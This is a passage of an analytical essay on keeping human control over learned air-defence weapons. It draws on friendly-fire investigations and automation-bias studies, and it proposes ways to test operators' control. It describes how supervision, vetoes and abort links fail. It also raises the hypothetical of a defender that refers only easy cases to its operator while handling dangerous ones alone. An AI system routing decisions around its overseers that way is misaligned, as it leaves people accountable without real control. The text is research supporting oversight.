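The published accounts don't give the number of tracks. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Observers on the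 cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the operators on duty did not know the identification equipment was failing. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary, explains that the ship's missile system blocks a shot at any target that gives a valid friendly reply. This safeguard can't protect a friendly aircraft when the equipment that receives the reply isn't working.

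Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes would have been far too late to protect either jet.

Investigators held the captain mainly responsible and found that his decision was wrong, given all the information he had. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also found that the crew trusted the accuracy of the ship's technology too much. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when something looks wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the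 carrier's group.

The Navy told reporters that it had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The identification problem also affected other ships, so better training on the Gettysburg alone would not have fixed it.

### Two cases from 2025 and 2026

Danish soldiers fired at a supposed drone in September 2025. They first reported firing about ten minutes after an airliner had passed overhead. The army later corrected the report, admitting that they had fired earlier, possibly while the airliner was passing (Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, based on AFP). Without reliable records of the time of each shot, investigators can't tell whether anyone controlled it.

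In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking several Gulf states with missiles and drones. US Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident. All six crew members ejected safely, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. There seem to be no public findings on what Kuwait's air-defence systems showed their operators.

### What carries over to learned systems

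The three official investigations do not all support more human control. On the Vincennes, the crew misread recorded data that were mostly right, so more automation might have helped. In the Tornado case, the crew trusted a machine that was wrong. On the Gettysburg, faulty equipment and poor decisions reinforced each other.

The same causes apply to learned systems. A learned defender can show its supervisor a label without the evidence behind it, and the supervisor may not know that a sensor is failing. Several simultaneous threats would also divide the supervisor's attention.

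Faults are harder for people to find and correct in a learned system than in one with written rules. Engineers could read Patriot's classification criteria, see that they were too broad, and narrow them. A neural network has no written criteria to read, retraining it can introduce new faults, and an enemy can search for inputs that mislead it. But a learned classifier might combine speed, climb and route better than a few written criteria, and could perhaps have recognised the Tornado as an aircraft.

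Official investigations are also a biased sample, because armed forces rarely publish reports on engagements that went well. The investigations show how control can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident, and most of those engagements did not end in friendly fire.

### When people agree with a wrong machine

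Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task, some with an aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted the aid.

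Professional experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Those who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although other indications showed no fire. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. The operator on the Vincennes who reported a descent may have made a similar mistake.

In the time-budget example, suppose the operator reviews three of the five tracks and, in line with these results, catches a wrong label on a reviewed track 35 per cent of the time. The chance of catching the mislabelled airliner is then 0.6 · 0.35 = 21 per cent. Giving the operator time to review all five tracks raises this only to 35 per cent. The 35 per cent detection rate comes from students doing a different task, so the example illustrates the problem but can't be used to predict how well air-defence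 crews would do.

Other studies found smaller effects. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed decision aids, mostly medical ones, and estimated that people were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision with wrong advice than with no advice. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and found that imperfect aids tended to improve performance if they were right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Removing the aid is therefore not an obvious remedy, since operators would avoid its mistakes but probably make more of their own.

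More recent experiments have studied decisions about using force. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a series of images, with 135 participants in one experiment and 423 in another. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

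Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course for operators could therefore increase over-reliance.

None of these participants were air-defence crews, who train for years and have much more at stake. Recent studies of serving officers have often measured their attitudes rather than their decisions. For example, Paul Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at two US war colleges and found that they did not automatically trust weapons that use AI. People who say they distrust a system might still follow its advice when they have ten seconds to respond, so testers need to observe crews making decisions.

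### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

A simple estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs for each aircraft. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) give the number that one person can supervise as

number of aircraft = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each aircraft can manage alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five aircraft (60/15 + 1). If an attack cuts the neglect time to 15 seconds, the number falls to two. A limit based on quiet patrols can therefore be far too high for combat. The formula also overestimates the number because it leaves out the time the supervisor needs to work out what has happened to an aircraft since last looking at it.

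Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that mostly flew themselves. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once a supervisor is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. If this also holds over very short periods, an operator with 50 seconds should plan for 35 seconds of work, which allows two 15-second decisions instead of three.

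One person can control many more robots by giving orders to groups. In a field exercise for DARPA's OFFSET programme in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report that the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time. This may be acceptable when searching a town, but in the time-budget example the overload would last longer than the whole attack.

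The swarm commander also didn't have to judge whether each robot had picked the right target. Readers can therefore infer little about control from a claim that one person can supervise 100 aircraft, unless it includes which decisions the person makes.

### Ways to keep control and how each fails

| Means of control | How it fails against several attackers | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
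| A person approves every engagement | Too little time, or approval without a real check | Attackers get through, or the defender shoots the wrong target with approval |
| A person supervises and can veto | The supervisor notices too late or is watching something else | The defender fires |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements | The attackers change the situation within the limits, or hide outside them | The defender fires on outdated assumptions, or holds fire when it should not |
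| An abort command | Jamming, a broken radio or a missile already in flight | The defender follows its built-in rule for a lost link |

An operator's approval adds little protection without independent information, so a second display from a different radar may protect an airliner better than a second operator watching the same screen. Engineers can also have the software present the most uncertain tracks first, so that the operator spends the available time where it helps most. This requires software that can detect its own uncertainty, and Patriot's symbol for the Tornado showed the crew no uncertainty.

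A veto needs a delay before firing that is long enough for a person to use:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command

If the supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice, 15 to decide and 1 to send the command, the software has to give more than 20 seconds' warning. If the software announces five planned shots at once, a supervisor who considers them one at a time would need about 80 seconds. A single command that stops every shot is much faster, but it leaves the defender open to the real attackers, so supervisors might hesitate to use it.

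Limiting the types of target a system may attack helps only to the extent that its software can recognise those types. A rule that allowed shots only at anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the software misidentified it as one.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of bystanders the defender can meet. According to the US Department of Defense, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air-traffic centre in Oman in the week ending 13 July 1988, an average of about 3.5 every 20 minutes. A 20-minute limit would not have kept a defender in that airspace away from airliners, but it could do so over an empty stretch of sea.

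Capping the number of engagements limits the damage. If the defender may fire twice before it has to ask again, a faulty classifier can cause it to destroy at most two wrong targets. But an enemy who knows about the cap can send two decoys first and attack while the defender waits for permission. Keeping the cap secret helps only until the enemy has seen the defender stop firing a few times.

Engineers can enforce most of these limits with run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides a learned policy. But someone still has to choose limits that suit the mission.

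An abort command depends on a link that the enemy has good reason to jam, most likely when it attacks. If the defender stops firing when it loses the link, the enemy can disarm it by jamming, but if it keeps firing, the supervisor can no longer control it. One compromise is to let the defender finish engagements that a person has already approved, but start new ones only against weapons that are about to hit it. That exception allows the same mistake as in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew also believed they were firing in self-defence.

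People can also lose control when the communication link works. In the Gettysburg incident, the warning came over a voice circuit, but nobody turned it into an order in time. Letting any authorised crew member order the weapon to stop directly would be faster, but it would also cause more mistaken stops.

### Do limits set before launch count as control?

There is a good argument that people can keep control by setting a weapon's limits before launch. People already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells and many homing missiles, and commanders make the important judgements before they fire. A commander who spends an hour choosing the area, time and permitted targets may exercise far more judgement than an operator with 15 seconds and a symbol marked "hostile". These limits also hold when the enemy jams the radio, while no form of live supervision is guaranteed to.

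The opposite argument is that attackers can undermine the commander's control by changing the situation after launch. Unlike a shell, a learned defender may pick a new target if the first one leaves. Suppose the commander released it because only hostile aircraft were in the area. Attacker 1 then flies toward an airway, and attacker 2 moves close to an airliner. The defender is still inside its time and area limits, but the commander's reason for releasing it no longer applies. If the defender fires anyway, it fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour no longer responds to the facts that matter to the commander. A longer mission also gives the attackers more time to create such a situation deliberately.

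Both arguments can be right about different missions, depending on how much the attackers can change without taking the defender outside its limits. Before launch, a commander could list every change that would justify calling off the attack, such as an airliner entering the area or the enemy surrendering. The commander would then check whether the limits exclude each change, tests show that the defender would hold fire, or a person could still intervene in time. If a likely change meets none of these conditions, the commander does not control what happens when it occurs.

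A 20-minute patrol over an empty sea could pass this check. A patrol in the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988 would have failed it unless the defender could reliably recognise airliners. Time and area limits would not have kept airliners away, and a supervisor might have had less than a minute to intervene.

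## How can human control be measured?

Researchers measure human control through things it depends on, such as whether a supervisor had enough time or caught the software's mistakes, because nobody can observe it directly. There is no accepted test yet. NATO's summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare still called for robust metrics, and the most detailed published experiments involve hospital patients, not weapons.

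### From a concept to things testers can check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has explicit boundaries that cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do. The defender might be able to hit an aircraft near an airway, for example, but its boundaries could rule out the shot.
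- People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Each action by the software links to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. For example, an operator with only five seconds to use a veto has authority but little ability.

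The links in the fourth property run in both directions. People making a decision should know at the time that they are responsible for what the software does with it, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. This requires a log of human decisions, including those made during design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

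Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes a similar list produced by a NATO research team. Its six dimensions, all matters of degree, are freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The paper also describes "nominal" human control, where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy and the person has little or no influence. A useful measure has to give nominal control a low score.

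It also matters whose control testers measure. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025) distinguishes control in advance from control in real time, and control by one person from control by several. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) also treats control as something several people exercise over a long period. A test that covers only the operator at the moment of firing would miss the control a commander exercised earlier by choosing the patrol area.

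*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly because direct oversight can limit an autonomous system's capabilities. Testers would then look mainly at the commander's orders, but they would still have to check whether the defender carries out the intent behind them when the attackers change the situation.

### The Dutch triage experiments

The Dutch research organisation TNO has a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control, according to TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications*. Two of its published experiments use a simulated hospital in a pandemic. A participant plays a doctor who sends each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients get worse while they wait. As in air defence, people must make decisions faster than is comfortable, but there is no adversary.

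Participants worked alone, decided with advice from the software, divided the patients with the software, or answered questions about their values and then watched the software make every decision.

| | 2021 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 health professionals | 21 people with no medical background |
| Order of conditions | The same for everyone | Alone first, then the other three in random order |
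| Measures | Thinking aloud, interviews and questionnaires | Felt control, compliance with guidelines, agreement with personal values, and simulated survival |

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports that the professionals felt adequately in control when the software advised them. But many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion. They thought the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, it came from ten non-experts who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. It is unclear how the professionals got the wrong impression, but their mistake shows that people can feel in control while misunderstanding the system they rely on.

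The professionals also made little use of the software's explanations. One said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet they later rated the explanations that came with the advice slightly above the middle of a five-point scale for usefulness. Testers should therefore record whether operators open an explanation, as well as asking whether they like it.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) divided control into three parts. Subjective control is how much control people feel they have. Normative control is whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines, and moral control is whether those decisions follow the person's own values.

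Participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the four conditions, even though in one they could only watch. The analysis included just 19 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The questions may also have measured control poorly, since one asked whether the decisions had distributed care well, and a person can agree with that without having controlled anything.

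To measure normative control, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged which decisions complied with the guidelines. Overall, 54 per cent did. Compliance was highest when people and software divided the patients, and lowest when people worked alone. But people working alone have complete control over the decisions, so this measure seems to capture the quality of decisions more than control over them. Practice may explain part of the result, because everyone worked alone first. The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for a sicker patient could lose marks.

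The measure of moral control failed. Decisions showed no relation to participants' stated values, and Van den Bosch and colleagues think their short questionnaire was unsuitable for measuring people's values. The score was also close to zero when software made every decision using those stated values, so the scoring method was probably part of the problem.

Neither experiment measured how often people caught wrong advice, which may be the most important thing to know about the operator of a weapon.

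### What each measure captures

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) sorts existing metrics by whether they describe the human, the machine or the team. It notes that human metrics rely heavily on subjective judgements, while machine metrics are largely objective and easier to apply at scale. Evaluators may therefore be inclined to test the machine thoroughly but only give the operator a questionnaire. Sorting measures by what they capture is more useful for testing control.

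| What it captures | What testers record | How it can look good without control |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time available minus time needed for an informed decision | Operators stop checking, so they decide quickly and seem to have time to spare |
| Understanding | How often operators correctly predict the defender's next action | The defender nearly always does the same thing, so a fixed guess is usually right |
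| Detection | Share of wrong recommendations that operators reject | Operators reject almost everything |
| Intervention | Success and delay of attempts to stop or redirect the defender | Operators try only in easy cases, and nobody counts the missed ones |
| Traceability | Share of shots that a log links to an informed person | Every shot has a signature, but the signer knew nothing about the system's weaknesses |

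A high approval rate doesn't measure human control. If operators approve 98 per cent of the software's recommendations, the software may nearly always be right, or the operators may be approving them without checking.

Testers can measure how much time operators need by having them make the same decisions without a time limit. They should count only correct decisions that operators made after checking independent information. The average understates how much time operators need. If a decision takes 12 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than 25, an operator with 15 seconds will regularly run out of time. When several aircraft attack, testers have to compare the time needed for all the decisions with the time left before the last safe moment to act.

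To test understanding, testers can freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask which attacker the defender will pursue next. Human-factors researchers have used such freezes since the 1980s to measure what pilots know about their situation. The score should allow for easy guesses:

skill = (share correct − share a fixed guess gets right) / (1 − share a fixed guess gets right)

If the defender pursues the nearest attacker 90 per cent of the time, an operator who predicts 92 per cent of its choices has a skill of only 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2.

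The success rate of interventions should be calculated as a share of all the times somebody needed to intervene. Suppose the defender needs stopping 30 times, and operators try ten times and succeed nine times. They succeed in 90 per cent of their attempts, but in only 30 per cent of the cases that needed intervention. The delay should be measured from when the evidence first appears on any display until the defender complies. Measuring only from when the operator notices the problem leaves out the time before that, which may be the longest part of the delay.

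Testers can check traceability by drawing a random sample of shots from the log and asking someone outside the unit to find who was responsible for each. The testers can then question those responsible about the defender's known faults.

### Inserting wrong targets

Testers can measure detection directly by inserting wrong recommendations on purpose. All the numbers in this example are invented.

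Defending software recommends targets in a simulator, and operators approve or reject each one. Testers insert 40 wrong recommendations into fights with one adversary and another 40 into fights with four. For each wrong recommendation, a second display shows enough information to expose the mistake, such as the height and route of an airliner that the software has marked as hostile.

| Adversaries | Wrong recommendations caught | Detection rate | 95 per cent interval |
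|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 40 | 90% | About 77 to 96% |
| 4 | 22 of 40 | 55% | About 40 to 69% |

Operators missed 4 wrong targets with one adversary and 18 with four. Detection fell by 35 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 51, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If these operators are typical, their approval is a much weaker safeguard against four adversaries than against one.

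The intervals assume that the 40 results are independent. If only four operators each judged ten wrong targets, one careless person could account for much of the drop. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same operator, the 40 results would carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. The interval for four adversaries would then widen to roughly 31 to 77 per cent, so testing many operators a few times each is better.

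The detection rate also leaves out correct recommendations. Suppose operators reject 5 per cent of these with one adversary and 40 per cent with four. With four adversaries, they then reject 55 per cent of the wrong targets and 40 per cent of the right ones, which is only slightly better than rejecting targets at random.

An operator's rejection prevents a wrong shot only if it comes before the missile is launched. If 6 of the 22 rejections came too late, operators prevented 16 of 40 wrong shots, or 40 per cent.

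Detection may have fallen because operators had too little time or because the screen was too crowded. Testers could separate these causes by spacing out the four attackers so that operators have as long for each decision as they had with one attacker. They could also compare four coordinated attackers with four independent ones, since attackers that share a plan might deliberately create confusing situations.

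Real detection rates could be lower still. Operators soon learn to expect mistakes if half of all recommendations in a test are wrong, but people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. If only 2 per cent of recommendations were wrong, testers would need 2,000 recommendations to include 40 wrong ones, which would take a little over eight hours per condition at 15 seconds each. The inserted mistakes should also resemble those the software makes, which testers can collect from their searches for failures.

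### Lost communications and unfamiliar behaviour

To measure control under jamming, testers can cut the link without warning, at random moments and for varying lengths of time. They should record how soon the operator notices, whether the defender follows its rule for a lost link, and whether the limits set before launch stop the wrong shots.

The results have to include fights in which the link is down. Suppose there are 40 wrong targets, and the link is down for 20 of them. Operators stop 11 of the 20 for which the link works, and the limits stop 8 of the 20 for which it is down. Together they stop 19 of 40, or about 48 per cent. Leaving out the fights without a link would raise the figure to 55 per cent.

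Testing with an unfamiliar policy takes more preparation. Operators first practise with one version of the defender until they can predict its behaviour. Testers then replace it with a retrained version that manoeuvres differently, without telling the operators. Some of the new version's unusual actions should be good and others mistakes, because otherwise operators could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual. Testers would compare the operators' predictions before and after the change, and measure how long operators take to report a difference.

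Combining one or four adversaries, a working or broken link, and a familiar or unfamiliar policy gives eight conditions. With 40 wrong targets in each and the same 2 per cent error rate, this takes 16,000 recommendations, or about 67 hours of decisions. Twenty operators would each need less than three and a half hours, plus training and breaks. Each operator should face the conditions in a different order, so that practice and tiredness don't distort the comparison, except that the surprise change of policy has to follow practice with the old one.

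Testers also need to count decisions that never reach an operator. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) examines software that allocates moral decisions within a team, with firefighting as an example. If a defender refers only easy cases to its operator, the operator's detection rate can be high while the defender handles the dangerous cases alone.

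### Who should assess control, and what can outsiders see?

An independent test organisation should choose the inserted mistakes and keep them secret until the trial, because the company that built the defender could otherwise adjust the display to make them easy to spot. The organisation should use ordinary crews, since a company's own test operators know the software unusually well. Several experts should decide in advance which recommendations count as wrong. Van den Bosch and colleagues relied on one nurse and suggest that more experts would improve the judgements.

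Human control needs to be assessed more than once. Boardman and McNeish call for a new assessment when individual systems become part of a larger system, and for ways to report a loss of human control. A crew that passed with one defender would therefore need another test before supervising four. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) argue that control can also vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and systems available.

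Boardman and McNeish also list sharing information with civil society as a way to build confidence. An air force could publish the number of crews, adversaries and inserted mistakes, and the detection rates with their intervals, without revealing how its sensors work. But even these figures could help an enemy. For example, a detection rate of 90 per cent against one adversary and 55 per cent against four would give an enemy good reason to attack with four.

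A safer option is to publish the pass mark before the trial and only the verdict afterwards. The testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret test plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan. Security-cleared members of a parliamentary committee could later read the plan and check that it matches the code. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the plan to fit the results, but the committee would need its own experts to judge whether the test was hard enough. An unclassified version of the trial, with the same crews and displays but invented aircraft, would let outside researchers assess the method.

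### Can a score measure responsibility?

One objection is that responsibility is a relationship between people, so no set of scores can capture it. A responsible person can explain a decision, answer for it and accept blame. Investigators can't tell from a detection rate of 90 per cent whether the operator deserves blame for any of the four wrong targets that got through. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that checking whether a system stays within its moral boundaries is "not a binary check" but a judgement about people, software and their surroundings. Scores can also do harm, because crews who know that testers insert airliners may learn to look only for airliners.

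Scores can rule out human control even though they can't prove it. Similarly, passing an eyesight test doesn't show that someone is a responsible driver, but a person who fails it should not be driving. If operators approve wrong targets as readily as right ones, their approval is not a check, even if the rules call it one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' ranking supports this use of scores. If responsibility should not exceed ability, a measurement of what operators can do in 15 seconds limits how much blame they can fairly carry.

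The reply doesn't settle what detection rate should count as a pass. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a detection rate of 90 per cent lets through one wrong target per 1,000 recommendations, and a rate of 55 per cent lets through four or five. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on what the targets are and what happens if the defender holds fire. Somebody has to make that choice, and the log should record the choice and who made it.
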